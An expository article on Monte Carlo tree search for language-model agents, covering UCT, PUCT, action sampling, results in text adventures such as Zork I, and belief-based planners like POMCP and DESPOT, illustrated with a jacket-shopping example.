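# Monte Carlo tree search for language-model agents in partially observable environments

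## What does Monte Carlo tree search need from its environment?

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) is a method for choosing actions one at a time when their consequences may not appear until many steps later. Before each real action, a program simulates many possible futures, records the results in a growing tree, and spends more of its remaining simulations on branches that have done well or that it has hardly tried. The method became famous through the board game Go. *Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Świechowski, Godlewski and colleagues, 2021) describes later uses outside games, including vehicle routing, scheduling, security patrols and planning chemical syntheses. Since about 2023, researchers have also used it with large language models (LLMs), neural networks trained to continue text, so that a program driven by such a model can look ahead before it acts.

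Monte Carlo tree search dates from 2006. In *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Coulom stored random games of Go as a growing tree and built a program, Crazy Stone, that won a computer-Go tournament. The same year, *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning* by Kocsis and Szepesvári introduced the rule for choosing branches that most later versions use.

### The four phases

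In a search tree, nodes represent states, such as a Go position, and edges represent actions. The root is the current state. Each round of the search goes through the same four phases.

In selection, the program starts at the root and walks down the stored tree, choosing an action at each node, until it reaches a node with an untried action. In expansion, it adds one new node for the state to which that action leads. In simulation, it plays on from the new node to the end of the game, picking moves at random in the simplest version. This run, called a rollout, yields a result, such as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. In backpropagation, the program follows the path back to the root, adding one to each node's visit count and updating each node's average with the result.

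The program repeats this until its time runs out, then takes the root action with the most visits or the highest average value. It can stop after any round and still have an action to choose. After acting, it searches again from its new position.

A single random rollout of Go is played very badly, but the average result of many rollouts carries information, and the program needs no expert judgement about unfinished positions. This mattered a great deal for Go. *A Survey of Monte Carlo Tree Search Methods* (Browne, Powley and colleagues, 2012) lists the lack of a reliable way to evaluate a half-played board among the main reasons Go had been so hard for computers.

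With few simulations, averaging their results estimates a position's value more accurately than taking the value of the best-looking move, even though a good player will pick the best continuation and not a typical one. Coulom compared the two estimates on positions from games played by the Go program Crazy Stone, checking each against the value after twice as many simulations. With 128 simulations, the average was off by about 6 points of Go score and the value of the best-looking move by about 42, because after so few tries the move with the highest value is often just the luckiest. The maximum became more accurate only at around 65,000 simulations. Planners built on language models run far fewer. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives 20 to 50 rollouts as typical for autonomous agents.

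### Choosing a branch

On the way down the tree, the program has to weigh the action that has done best so far against actions about which it knows little. The standard rule is UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees). For an action *a* in a state *s*, it computes

UCT(s, a) = Q(s, a) + C · √( ln N(s) / N(s, a) )

and the program takes the action with the highest score. Q(s, a) is the average result of the action so far, N(s) the number of visits to the state, and N(s, a) the number of times the program has taken the action there. The constant C sets the weight of exploration; Świechowski and colleagues give √2 as the usual first value to test when results lie between 0 and 1. The second term is a bonus that shrinks as the program tries the action and grows, slowly, while it tries the alternatives. An untried action has an infinite score. The search therefore tries everything at a node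 once before it tries anything twice.

Suppose a node has ten visits, 7 to action A with an average result of 0.6 and 3 to action B with an average of 0.5. With an exploration constant of C = √2, A scores 0.6 + 0.81 = 1.41 and B scores 0.5 + 1.24 = 1.74, so the search picks B despite its lower average. If B then returns 0, its average drops to 0.375, but it still leads by 1.47 to 1.43 and is tried again. After a second 0, B scores 1.30 and A scores 1.44, so the search goes back to A. With C below about 0.33, the search would have picked A instead of B after the first ten visits.

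The rule comes from the study of bandit problems, in which a gambler faces a row of slot machines with unknown payouts and must keep deciding which one to play. The bonus at C = √2 has a statistical meaning there. If the payouts of a machine are independent draws, the probability that its true mean lies above its average plus the bonus is at most t⁻⁴ after *t* plays in all, or one in ten thousand at *t* = 10. So the score is an optimistic estimate of how good an action could still turn out to be. (Both scores in the example are above 1, the highest result possible, which means that after ten visits the bound rules out nothing and the bonus is doing most of the work.)

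In a tree, the payouts are not independent draws, because the program's choices further down keep changing as it learns. Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that, with a suitable constant, the approach's probability of recommending a wrong action at the root still falls to zero as the number of simulations grows. Their proof covers problems that end within a fixed number of steps, with a fixed number of actions per state and bounded rewards.

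### States and observations

That proof assumes a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition model that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward function. "Markov" means that once the current state is known, how the agent got there makes no difference to what happens next. A solution is a policy, which assigns an action to every state. The best policy has the highest expected reward.

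A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) has all of these parts, but the agent receives an observation instead of seeing the state. An observation model gives the probability of each observation in each state. In a card game, for example, a player sees their own hand and the table, and many deals fit what they see. The player's evidence is the history, the sequence of actions and observations so far, and a good player uses all of it.

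Random transitions differ from hidden states, and MCTS handles them fairly well. One test problem in Kocsis and Szepesvári's paper involved sailing a boat across a grid while the wind shifts. Their algorithm only needed to sample what the wind might do.

### An agent in a shop

An LLM agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop with an environment. The program gives the model an observation, the model writes an action, and the program carries out the action and returns the next observation. In *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2024), the choice of action depends on the original instruction and all earlier observations and actions. Many agents also let the model write out its reasoning between actions, but this text does not change the environment.

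Suppose a user tells a language-model agent to buy a blue rain jacket in size M for under $80 from an online shop. Each page has about 100 elements the agent could click, such as links, filters, size buttons, menus and the basket. The shop reorders its results and swaps its offers between visits. The results page shows pictures and prices but no stock levels, so the agent has to open a jacket's own page to find out whether it is available in M.

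Without search, the agent would click whatever the model wrote first. Search can use the model in three roles, which Li (2025) calls policy, transition model and evaluator in *A Survey on LLM Test-Time Compute via Search*.

- It can propose actions. Given the shop's home page, it might suggest typing "blue rain jacket" into the search box, or opening the outdoor department. Depending on the prompt it returns one action, several, or a probability for each action on a list.
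- It can predict the next state. Given a page and a click, it writes what the following page would probably contain. A model in this job is a world model. Li reproduces an example from a block-stacking puzzle, in which the model works out that the brown block was on the table and is now in the hand.
- It can score states. Given a page, it estimates how close the agent is to finishing the purchase, and this estimate, a value function, can stand in for a rollout to the end.

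Two of these jobs have close counterparts in game programs. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes AlphaZero, which learned move probabilities and value estimates from games against itself and used them to guide its search. A language model can make similar proposals and estimates from its general training, without having practised on the shop, but their quality is much less certain. Zhu, Tang and Yue (2026) argue in *SYMPHONY* that a single model, asked several times for proposals, tends to return near copies of the same idea, so the search explores a narrow set of branches. To avoid this, they spread the calls over several different models.

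Monte Carlo tree search needs a way to score outcomes. In Go, the rules decide who has won. Wei and colleagues find tree search most effective where something equally reliable can check the final answer, such as a numeric checker in mathematics or unit tests in programming. Shopping also has a clear end point, since the agent either bought the right jacket or didn't, but when the purchase is only simulated, someone or something has to guess whether it would have gone through.

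### Three requirements

Kocsis and Szepesvári start from an MDP with a limited number of actions and a generative model, a procedure that takes a state and an action and returns a sample of what follows. Put as demands on an environment, their assumptions come to this:

- a manageable list of actions in every state;
- a way to try any action from any state, as often as the search requires;
- knowledge of the current state.

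Go meets all three requirements without any special setup. Its rules define the list of actions completely, and trying a move takes very little compute. Coulom could run more than half a million simulations from each of 1,500 positions just to tune one formula. The list is still long. *Learning to Play* (2026) puts it at around 200 moves per position, compared with about 35 in the middle game of chess, and it is twice as long as the list of clickable elements in the shop. Whether a list is manageable depends as much on the compute needed for each trial as on the list's length.

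In a board game, a program can try a move from any position by setting up the board in memory and applying the rules, and the same move always leads to the same next position. AlphaZero was given no knowledge of its games beyond those rules. Where nobody can write the rules down, a program may be able to learn a substitute. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) presents MuZero, which learns a model of how its environment behaves and searches inside that model. It matched AlphaZero's superhuman strength at the board games and also did very well at Atari video games. The search therefore needs a usable model of its environment, and written rules are the most convenient kind.

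As for the current state, Go is a game of perfect information: both players can see the whole board and know every earlier move.

Many tasks where researchers have applied search with language models also suit the algorithm. When a model solves a mathematics problem step by step, the state is just the text written so far. Nothing is hidden, and the program can return to any earlier point by copying that text back into the prompt. Wei and colleagues note that most of this work treats the evolving text as the entire environment, with each step leading to exactly one next state. The only difficulty is listing the possible actions, because the next step of an argument could be almost any sentence. Zhou and colleagues call the ability to undo steps a potentially strong assumption of MCTS, and say the ease of resetting text is the key motivation for their own method.

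The shop is harder to search. With a budget of 20 to 50 rollouts, plain UCT cannot try each of 100 elements on a single page even once, so it never gets to use its formula to pick an action for a second try. In Kocsis and Szepesvári's experiments with artificial two-player games, the number of simulations before UCT settled on the right move grew roughly as B^(D/2), where B is the branching factor (the number of actions at each node) and D is the depth. The shop is not a two-player game, but with 100 actions and a purchase six clicks away, that formula gives a million simulations. The actual number of actions is higher than 100 because the search box accepts any text. The search therefore needs some way to favour likely actions, such as PUCT, a variant of UCT that multiplies the exploration bonus by a prior probability for each action.

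Trying any action from any state is harder still because the agent has no copy of the shop. It can ask a language model to imagine the next page, though the real page may look different. Or it can click on the real site and then try to undo the action, which works for opening a menu but may fail for placing an order. Li's survey marks actions in reasoning tasks as reversible, those in goal-directed conversation as irreversible, and those in web navigation as "maybe". The changing pages add to the difficulty. The search can handle randomness, as the sailing boat shows, but it cannot draw a new sample whenever it needs one because the shop's owner decides when the offers change.

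The state of an online shop includes its stock database, but the agent sees only pages. Li, citing earlier work on web agents, makes this point about web navigation generally. Suppose the results page shows two suitable jackets, one for $55 and one for $75, and the cheaper one is sold out in size M. The page would look the same if it were in stock. The agent knows only its history, and Zhou and colleagues' method treats that history as the state, storing the instruction and the actions and observations so far in each node. In a mathematics problem the history and the state are the same, but in the shop the history may not show whether the jacket is in stock. If a world model always simulates the $55 jacket as available, the search will give that branch a perfect average, and further simulations will only make the average look more certain. The classical way to keep both possibilities open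 is to plan over a belief, a probability distribution over the hidden states that fit the history.

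## What happens when there are too many possible actions?

Because UCT tries every action at a node once before repeating any, its first 100 simulations in the jacket shop each try a different click on the home page. The 101st is the first to return to an earlier click and explore what might follow it. Trying every pair of clicks once takes at least 10,000 simulations, and there are 100⁵ = 10¹⁰ possible five-click paths.

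In the extreme case, described in *Online algorithms for POMDPs with continuous state, action, and observation spaces* (Sunberg and Kochenderfer, 2017), an action is a real number, such as a steering angle. There is always another untried action, so UCT never tries the same one twice.

Free text brings a language-model agent close to that extreme. Researchers have studied this mostly in text adventures such as Zork I, where the player types commands like "open trapdoor" and the game answers with a description. *Interactive Fiction Games* (Hausknecht, Ammanabrolu and colleagues, 2019) introduced Jericho, a toolkit that lets programs play such games. A vocabulary of 700 words allows 240 billion four-word commands. Perhaps 100 million of those are commands the game can parse, and perhaps a hundred would change anything in the player's current situation. Zork I accepts commands of up to five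 words, and Kim and Hwang (2025) put the number of possible commands at 1.64 × 10¹⁴ per step in *Dual-Scale World Models for LLM Agents Towards Hard-Exploration Problems*.

Players of text games use a much narrower range of commands than the number of possible commands suggests. *NAIL* (2019) collected 188 game walkthroughs, in which the 100 most common verbs account for 95% of all commands. A program that knows what people usually do with a lantern or a locked chest can therefore focus on a much smaller set of likely actions, and language models are trained on a great deal of text about such objects.

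### Widening the list gradually

Progressive widening keeps the UCT formula but limits how many children it can choose from. A node with N visits may have at most about

k · N^α

children, where the designer sets k and α, with α between 0 and 1. Each time a simulation reaches the node, the program compares the number of children with this limit. If there is room, it adds a new action. Otherwise it applies UCT to the actions it already has.

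With k = 1 and α = 0.5, a node with 50 visits has about 7 children, averaging about 7 visits each. The limit reaches 100 children only after 10,000 visits, but it keeps rising, so the rule never permanently excludes an action.

According to *A0C* (2018), which adapts AlphaZero to continuous actions, Coulom introduced widening in 2007 for problems with finite lists of actions. The formula doesn't specify which action to add next, and with a small budget that choice matters more than the values of k and α. In the shop, adding elements in page order would fill the tree with the logo and menu links before it reached a jacket. Sunberg and Kochenderfer note that widening works especially well when the program tries preferred actions first. The robot planner in *Long-Horizon Multi-Object Rearrangement via Distilled Tree Search over Continuous Actions* (2026) draws each new action from a learned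 policy.

Random transitions can also create too many branches under each action, because one click can lead to many slightly different pages, each starting its own branch. *Gaussian Process Aggregation for Root-Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search with Continuous Actions* (2025) gives this as the reason for double progressive widening, which also caps the number of outcomes stored under each action. Once an action reaches its cap, the program returns to an outcome it has already seen.

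### Giving each action a prior

PUCT changes the formula itself:

PUCT(s, a) = Q(s, a) + C · P(a | s) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

P(a | s) is the prior probability of action *a*, which a language model can supply. The "1 +" in the denominator keeps an untried action's score finite, so the search can skip some actions entirely.

Suppose C = 1, untried actions start with a value of 0, and one click that has already been tried averages 0.5. The bonus for an untried click with a prior of 0.3 exceeds 0.5 by the node's third visit, but with a prior of 0.01 it doesn't reach 0.5 until 2,500 visits. In practice, both take a little longer because the tried click also has a bonus. A search with 50 simulations would not try the click with the 0.01 prior.

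That is the intended effect, but it makes the search only as good as the prior. Xiong, Pu and colleagues (2026) argue in *PriorZero* that a fixed language-model prior limits exploration because it reflects how plausible an action sounds, not what the action does in the particular game. At the root of the tree, their system mixes the language model's prior equally with one from a network trained on the game. At deeper nodes, it uses only the network's prior. They also keep retraining the language model. With a 3-billion-parameter language model, the system learned faster than the same search without the language model on two of four Jericho games and ended with higher scores on the other two.

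### Sampling a handful of actions

PUCT still needs a list of actions to assign probabilities to. When the actions can't all be listed, the program can have the language model propose a few and treat those as the node's only children. Five proposals per page reduce the ten billion five-step paths to 5⁵ = 3,125.

In *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces*, Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2021) tested how much considering only a sample of the possible moves weakens play in Go. They trained versions of MuZero that sampled 15, 25, 50 or 100 of the 362 moves at each node. The version that sampled 50 played nearly as well as the one that considered every move. In the video game Ms. Pac-Man, which has 18 actions, three samples were nearly enough, but two were not. They ran each setting only once.

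They also worked out what happens to the prior. If the program draws actions according to the model's probabilities and then multiplies the bonus by the same probabilities, it counts the model's preferences twice. The corrected prior is

P̂(a) ∝ P(a) · (share of the draws that gave a) / (probability of drawing a)

When the program samples directly from P, each action's prior is its share of the draws. If five draws from the model give the search box three times and two links once each, their priors are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2.

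Hubert and colleagues prove that sampled search approaches full search as the number of samples grows. With few samples, the search can miss the right action. Suppose the shop keeps its rain jackets behind a link labelled "Outlet", and the model proposes that link 5% of the time. Five independent draws all miss it with probability 0.95⁵, or about 77%. Twenty draws all miss it about 36% of the time, and getting the risk under 5% takes 59 draws. If every draw misses the link, it has no node in the tree, and more searching below that page can't recover it.

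The chance of missing a needed action grows with the length of the path. If a purchase takes five particular clicks and the model proposes each of them 20% of the time, a tree built from five sampled actions per page contains the whole path only about 14% of the time.

In Go, MuZero trained over a very large number of games, drawing new samples each time, and Hubert and colleagues added random noise at the root so that unlikely moves would sometimes be considered. A shopping agent that buys one jacket with a fixed model lacks both and has one attempt at drawing the right action. Hubert and colleagues suggest combining sampling with progressive widening, which draws further samples at often-visited nodes. A language-model agent could do the same by asking the model for more actions.

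### Duplicates and invalid commands

The 36% figure assumes independent draws, but Zhu and colleagues found that a single language model often returns near copies. "Blue rain jacket", "rain jacket blue" and "blue waterproof jacket" are different searches in the shop but probably lead to much the same results page. The program gives each its own node, visit count and average, so it uses simulations to estimate much the same value three times.

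Robot planners face a similar problem because actions sampled from a continuous range are often close together. The method in *Parallelization of Monte Carlo Tree Search in Continuous Domains* (2020) uses the result of one action to update the statistics of similar actions, weighted by how similar they are. Similarity is easy to compute for steering angles but harder for actions on a website, where two differently worded searches may be equivalent and two buttons labeled "Add to basket" can add different jackets.

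Models also propose actions that do not exist, such as a button that is not on the page or a verb the game does not know, and each one can use up a simulation. The agent in *Sequential Planning in Large Partially Observable Environments guided by LLMs* (Paul, 2023) records invalid and already explored actions for each state and lists them in the prompt as actions to avoid. It asks the model for new actions only where the score for exploring further is higher than that of the best known branch, and the exploration score falls as the share of untried actions shrinks. On ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of science tasks, its average reward was 124% higher than the best earlier method's. Wei and colleagues also point to formal rules about which actions an agent may take, which remove infeasible branches without error and with little computation.

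Kim and Hwang show the model a list of valid commands as a hint but still let it write others, because a strict list can reduce variety and free writing produces many invalid commands. This substantially improved their basic agents, though someone still had to supply the list.

### MC-DML and the trapdoor

*Monte Carlo Planning with Large Language Model for Text-Based Game Agents* (Shi, Fang and Chen, 2025) tests MC-DML, a planner that uses a language model's prior in PUCT, on nine Jericho games. An earlier planner, LLM-MCTS, used a language model in the same role for household tasks. Its prior stayed the same throughout the search, while MC-DML's changes when simulated games fail.

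During a simulation, the program gives OpenAI's GPT-3.5 the previous observation, the last action, the current observation and a numbered list of valid actions, and asks for the number of the action most worth exploring. It then takes the probabilities of the 20 likeliest replies, assigns a fixed low score to any action missing from them, and flattens the result into a prior. The flattening is so strong that if GPT-3.5 gives nearly all the probability to one action out of 16 and the other 15 are missing, that action gets only about 33% of the prior and each of the others about 4.5%. If the model wrongly ranks a good action low, the search tries it later but does not remove it from the tree.

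New nodes get their values from rollouts of random valid actions. The search looks 10 steps ahead, and if even the best action has received no reward, it runs again, looking 30 steps ahead.

Shi and colleagues use the term "in-trial memory" for the short history in the prompt. They also add a cross-trial memory. When a simulated game ends in failure, GPT-3.5 generates one sentence of advice from the log. Later simulations from the same root include up to three of these sentences in the prompt.

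MC-DML does no training. The MC-DML paper compares it with two older systems, PUCT-RL and MC-LAVE-RL, which alternate between tree search and training a network on the results. Both needed four rounds of this, each with 25 planning sessions. MC-LAVE-RL also raises an action's exploration bonus when similarly worded actions have done well.

| Game | Valid actions per step | Maximum score | GPT-3.5 alone | PUCT-RL | MC-LAVE-RL | MC-DML |
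|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zork I | 16.0 | 350 | 0 | 38.2 | 45.2 | 48.7 |
| Deephome | 19.5 | 300 | 1 | 28.6 | 35 | 67 |
| Ludicorp | 14.5 | 150 | 4 | 18 | 22.8 | 19.7 |
| Pentari | 5.2 | 70 | 5 | 64 | 68 | 70 |
| Detective | 7.2 | 360 | 30 | 322 | 330 | 346.7 |
| Library | 7.7 | 30 | 6 | 19 | 19 | 21 |
| Balances | 23.2 | 50 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Temple | 15.3 | 35 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Ztuu | 34.0 | 100 | 0 | 5 | 7 | 23.7 |

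MC-DML gets the best score on six games, ties for it on two, and scores lower than MC-LAVE-RL on Ludicorp. It does very well on the short games with few actions but gets about a seventh of the points in Zork I.

Shi and colleagues' ablations, which removed parts of the system, suggest that the gains have different sources in different games. On Zork I, removing the cross-trial memory lowers the score from 48.7 to 38.3, about the same as PUCT-RL's. Removing both memories and fixing the search depth lowers it to 31.7, close to the 31.9 that PUCT-RL scored in its first round of search, before any training. Most of the advantage on Zork I therefore seems to come from the memories, and little from GPT-3.5's general knowledge. On Ztuu, nearly all of it comes from the adaptive depth, since MC-DML scores 7.8 with a fixed depth. Deephome gives the strongest evidence that the prior itself helps, because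 even the version without memories or adaptive depth averaged 51 there, though scores varied widely between runs. The ablations don't include a version with a uniform prior, which would have measured the language model's contribution directly.

The trapdoor in Zork I is an example of how the cross-trial memory affects the search. Early in the game, the player can open a trapdoor, which earns points immediately, or take a lantern, which earns nothing. The trapdoor leads into the dark, where a player without a light soon dies. Without the memory, the search gives the trapdoor an average value of 13.02 and the lantern 12.66, so the agent opens the trapdoor. With the memory, GPT-3.5 responds to the simulated deaths by writing advice along the lines of carrying a light into dark places, and the final averages are 4.41 for the trapdoor and 14.26 for the lantern.

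By then the search has spent 252 of the 350 simulations on the lantern and 21 on the trapdoor. Their priors are 0.22 and 0.16, and Shi and colleagues set C to 50 because the game's scores are large. The formula gives the lantern 14.26 + 0.81 = 15.1 and the trapdoor 4.41 + 6.80 = 11.2, so the search no longer chooses the trapdoor, despite its much larger bonus.

MC-DML always runs 50 simulations per valid action, so a step with seven valid actions gets the 350 simulations, and an average step in Zork I gets about 800. Plain UCT could try every action many times with that many simulations, so the experiment tests whether a language model helps the search use plentiful simulations well. It does not test the shop's problem of choosing among 100 actions with 50 rollouts.

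The list of valid actions matters even more. MC-DML and all but one of the systems Shi and colleagues compared it with choose from a list that Jericho supplies. Jericho builds this list by filling command templates with the objects in sight, running each resulting command, checking whether it changed the game world, and restoring the saved game. This makes the games much slower, according to *Language Decision Transformers with Exponential Tilt for Interactive Text Environments* (2023), but it cuts trillions of commands to about 16 before the search begins. A shopping website doesn't supply such a list, and building one the same way would require trying every action, including clicking "Place order".

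In Hausknecht and colleagues' experiments, an agent that chose from the list earned 10.7% of the maximum score, averaged over 32 games. An agent that had to assemble commands from templates earned 6.1%, even though this second agent had used the list in training. Newer systems still depend on the list, including PriorZero and the system in *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), whose prompt includes a warning that any command outside the list will fail.

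### Stronger models

GPT-3.5 scored nothing on Zork I by itself, which made it easy for search to look good. Kim and Hwang later ran a simple agent that alternates between written reasoning and actions, with the valid commands as a hint. Its best score on Zork I averaged 48.3, almost exactly MC-DML's result, after 1,000 steps in the game. They put MC-DML's consumption at around 400,000. Their own system, GLoW, reached 73.0 in 1,000 steps. It keeps an archive of promising positions, returns to one by replaying the commands that led there, and has the language model compare several attempts from that point. (They count the highest score over many short episodes, so the comparison is loose.)

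Other tests don't give the model a list of actions. In *TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025), models played 25 classic adventure games by typing free commands for up to 500 steps. They had no tree search but could return to earlier saved positions. GPT-5 reached 37.8% of the games' milestones, and 70.0% with the official hint booklets. As the games went on, models tended to repeat earlier actions and walk in circles. In *Playing With AI* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 also typed free commands to play Zork I. None scored more than about 75 of the 350 points, though that is still more than MC-DML scored with a list and a search.

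All of these models are now out of date. *Claude Opus 5 just beat my text based adventure game*, a post from August 2026, describes a ten-room adventure that its author wrote in April as a private test. An agent running Claude Opus 5 was the first to finish it. None of the free-text tests compared a model with and without tree search, so they don't show how much search would improve a strong model's choices.

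Learning from failed attempts helped MC-DML a great deal on Zork I, but results elsewhere are mixed. Every system in the table stopped at 10 points on Balances, a game about collecting spells. An agent in *Meta-TTL* (2026) went from 10 to 25 in six episodes of at most 50 steps, because a second model rewrote its guidance after each episode. Epoch AI, a research group, had Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 play the card game Earthborne Rangers up to 30 times and encouraged them to take notes, but saw no improvement. MC-DML may have had an easier task because it applied its advice to the same position where the earlier simulation had gone wrong.

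## How can a tree search plan when the state is hidden?

MC-DML simulated the player's death in the dark below the trapdoor by running Zork I itself. Every simulation started from an exact copy of the saved game, including rooms the player had not yet entered. An agent shopping for a jacket has only the pages it has read, so its search has to allow for every state of the shop that is consistent with those pages.

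### Updating a belief

The agent starts with a belief and revises it after each action and observation. Bayes' theorem gives the revision:

B′(s′) ∝ Z(o | s′, a) · Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) · B(s)

B(s) is the probability of state *s* before the action, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action *a* turns it into s′, and Z(o | s′, a) is the probability of observation *o* in that new state. The sum gives the probability of each new state s′ before the observation is taken into account. Multiplying by Z then gives more weight to states in which the observation was likely. The ∝ sign means the results still need scaling to add up to 1.

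Suppose the agent gives the $55 jacket a 60% chance of being in stock in size M. It then notices a "selling fast" badge, which the shop puts on 20% of jackets that are in stock in M and on 60% of those that have sold out. The two products are 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 for "in stock" and 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 for "sold out", so the new probability that the jacket is in stock is one third. (Reading a badge doesn't change the stock, so the transition part drops out.)

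A belief contains all the information in the history about the hidden state. The best action therefore depends only on the belief, as Solinas, Haluška and colleagues (2026) explain in *Belief Embedding Tree Search*. This makes a POMDP equivalent to an MDP whose states are beliefs. MCTS works on MDPs, so in principle it could search this one directly.

Practical planners approximate because two obstacles make exact planning over beliefs impractical. The first, the curse of dimensionality, is that a belief needs one number for every state, and 20 yes-or-no facts about a shop already make 2²⁰, or about a million, states. The second, the curse of history, is that the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of steps. PocMan, a version of Pac-Man in which the player senses only what is nearby or in a direct line of sight, has 4 actions and 1,024 possible observations, which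 allow 4,096 continuations after one step and about 69 billion after three. *Ensuring Logic in the Fog* (Zhou, Gao and Yu, 2026) also cites the result that, for tasks with no fixed end, no algorithm can find the best policy in every case.

### POMCP

*Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs* (Silver and Veness, 2010) introduced POMCP (partially observable Monte-Carlo planning), which uses random sampling to address both the curse of dimensionality and the curse of history. It needs only a simulator that takes a state and an action and returns a next state, an observation and a reward, rather than a table of probabilities.

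Each node in its tree is a history. Each simulation begins with a particle, one complete hidden state drawn from the current belief. At each node, the program picks an action by applying UCT to the statistics stored for that history. The simulator then updates the hidden state and returns an observation, and the program follows the branch for that observation. The rest of the simulation runs as in ordinary MCTS, except that the program also stores a copy of the simulated state at each history it visits.

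The agent then takes the best action in the real environment and receives an observation. The node for that action and observation becomes the new root, and the states stored there become the new belief. The program deletes the other branches because their histories can no longer happen.

A small problem shows what this achieves. A prize is behind one of two doors, each equally likely. Opening the right door gives a reward of 10, and opening the wrong one gives −10. Before opening either, the agent may look, which gives −1 and reveals where the prize is, or wait, which gives 0 and reveals nothing. After waiting, each door gives 10 half the time and −10 the other half, so waiting has a value of 0. After looking, the agent always opens the right door, so looking has a value of 10 − 1 = 9.

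In POMCP's tree, waiting leads to a single node because the observation is always the same. Simulations with the prize on the left and simulations with the prize on the right all pass through that node and share one average for "open the left door", which settles near 0. Looking leads to two nodes, one for each possible observation. Only simulations with the prize on the left reach the "left" node, so opening the left door there always gives a reward of 10. The search therefore ends up choosing to look, without needing a rule that rewards information.

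The search needs some simulations to find that looking is better than waiting. With random rollouts, its initial estimate for looking is lower, because a simulated agent that looks and then opens a random door averages −1, against 0 for waiting. The estimate rises towards 9 only after the tree has grown past the observation and the search has tried both doors there. A planner with 50 rollouts and 100 possible clicks per page may never get that far, unless its rollouts or value estimates already use what the simulated agent has seen.

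Silver and Veness prove that POMCP's tree search converges to the optimal values as the number of simulations grows. For a history with N visits, the remaining bias shrinks in proportion to log N / N. The proof treats each history as a state of a larger MDP and shows that drawing hidden states from the belief produces simulated histories with the right probabilities, so Kocsis and Szepesvári's result for UCT carries over. The proof requires the true belief at the root, a problem that ends within a fixed number of steps and a suitable exploration constant. A set of particles matches the true belief only as the set grows without limit. The theorem applies to the POMDP that the simulator describes, so it does not guarantee optimal values in an environment that behaves differently.

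In RockSample, a standard test, a robot on a grid must find out which rocks are valuable, collect them and leave. On an 11 × 11 grid with 11 rocks, POMCP scored 20.0 with one second of computing per move. The planner SARSOP scored 21.6 after about 1,000 seconds of preparation with an explicit model, and POMCP matched it with four seconds per move. In PocMan, which has around 10⁵⁶ states, POMCP averaged 260 points without any knowledge of the game, twice the average of plain rollouts without a tree. The program used for these tests could run hundreds of thousands of simulations per second.

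### Running out of particles

Every real step discards most of the sampled states, or particles. In Silver and Veness's small example tree, for an environment with 50 states, three of nine simulations pass through the history that actually occurs, and the states from those three form the new belief. After more steps the set may shrink to a few distinct states or to none, which they call particle deprivation. If the true state has dropped out, ordinary updates are unlikely to recover it, because every new particle descends from an old one.

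The program can refill the particle set by drawing states from the previous belief, simulating the agent's last action, and keeping only the resulting states whose simulated observation matches the real one. If the observation has a probability of 1 in 1,000, the program needs about 1,000 tries for each particle it keeps.

A language-model agent would run out of particles early. Suppose 10 of its 50 simulations try the click it then makes, and the page that appears had a 5% chance of appearing. There is about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) that none of those 10 simulations produced that page, which would leave the agent with no particles. Even 5% is too high for pages of free text, because a simulated page will almost never match the real one word for word.

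One remedy is to keep every particle and weight it by the probability of the observation given that particle's state, which requires a model that can calculate this probability. The filter then usually copies the heavily weighted particles and drops the rest, so after many rounds most of the set consists of copies of a few states. Solinas and colleagues note that the number of particles needed to prevent this grows exponentially with the dimension of the state.

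Silver and Veness instead altered some particles at random and kept those that still fitted the evidence. For Battleship they swapped or moved ships, and for PocMan they moved one or two ghosts. Someone has to design such changes for each problem. In PocMan the program checked the new particles only against the latest observation, so it could bring back states that earlier observations had ruled out.

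The 2026 planner BETS, from Solinas and colleagues, stores a learned summary of the belief at each node and generates new particles from it at every update. On a 20 × 20 RockSample grid with 20 rocks, it scored 15.0. POMCPOW, Sunberg and Kochenderfer's extension of POMCP that limits how many observations branch from each action, scored 4.3 with the same number of simulations, though it had no hand-written rollout policy. BETS must first train on each problem with a simulator that reveals the true hidden state, and a live website provides no such simulator.

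### DESPOT

DESPOT, a planner from 2013, fixes the random outcomes in advance by sampling a set of scenarios, each with a starting state and all the random numbers a simulation will need. Within a scenario, the same sequence of actions then always produces the same observations. With 500 scenarios, a three-step search of PocMan has at most 4³ × 500 = 32,000 histories at its deepest level, compared with 69 billion in the full tree. At each node the program chooses one action for all the scenarios that share that history, so looking would still be worthwhile in the two-door problem.

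DESPOT also keeps an upper and a lower bound on the value of each node and skips branches whose upper bound is too low to matter. Its results depend heavily on those bounds. In tests by Solinas and colleagues, DESPOT scored 19.5 on a 15 × 15 RockSample grid, close to BETS's 20.8. On the 20 × 20 grid, where the usual upper bound was infeasible to compute and DESPOT had to use a crude one, it scored 0.3.

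### Determinization and strategy fusion

A much simpler method, determinization, leaves the belief out of the tree. The program samples many complete hidden states, plans for each as if the agent could see it, and takes the action with the best average result. Determinization made GIB, a bridge program introduced in 1998, roughly as strong as human experts. GIB dealt the unseen cards at random in ways consistent with the play so far, solved each deal with all the cards face up, and chose the card with the highest total score across the deals.

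In the two-door problem, determinization picks the wrong action every time. Whichever door hides the prize in a sampled state, waiting and then opening that door earns 10, while looking first earns 9. Waiting therefore averages 10 and looking 9, so the agent waits. Each door then averages 0, so the agent gets 0 on average when it could have had 9 by looking. Sampling more states doesn't help, because each one gives the same 10 and 9. The method would look only if looking carried no penalty, so it never gives up reward to gain information. In the shop, it would treat opening a jacket's page just to check the stock as a wasted click, because the agent in each sampled shop already knows whether the jacket is in stock.

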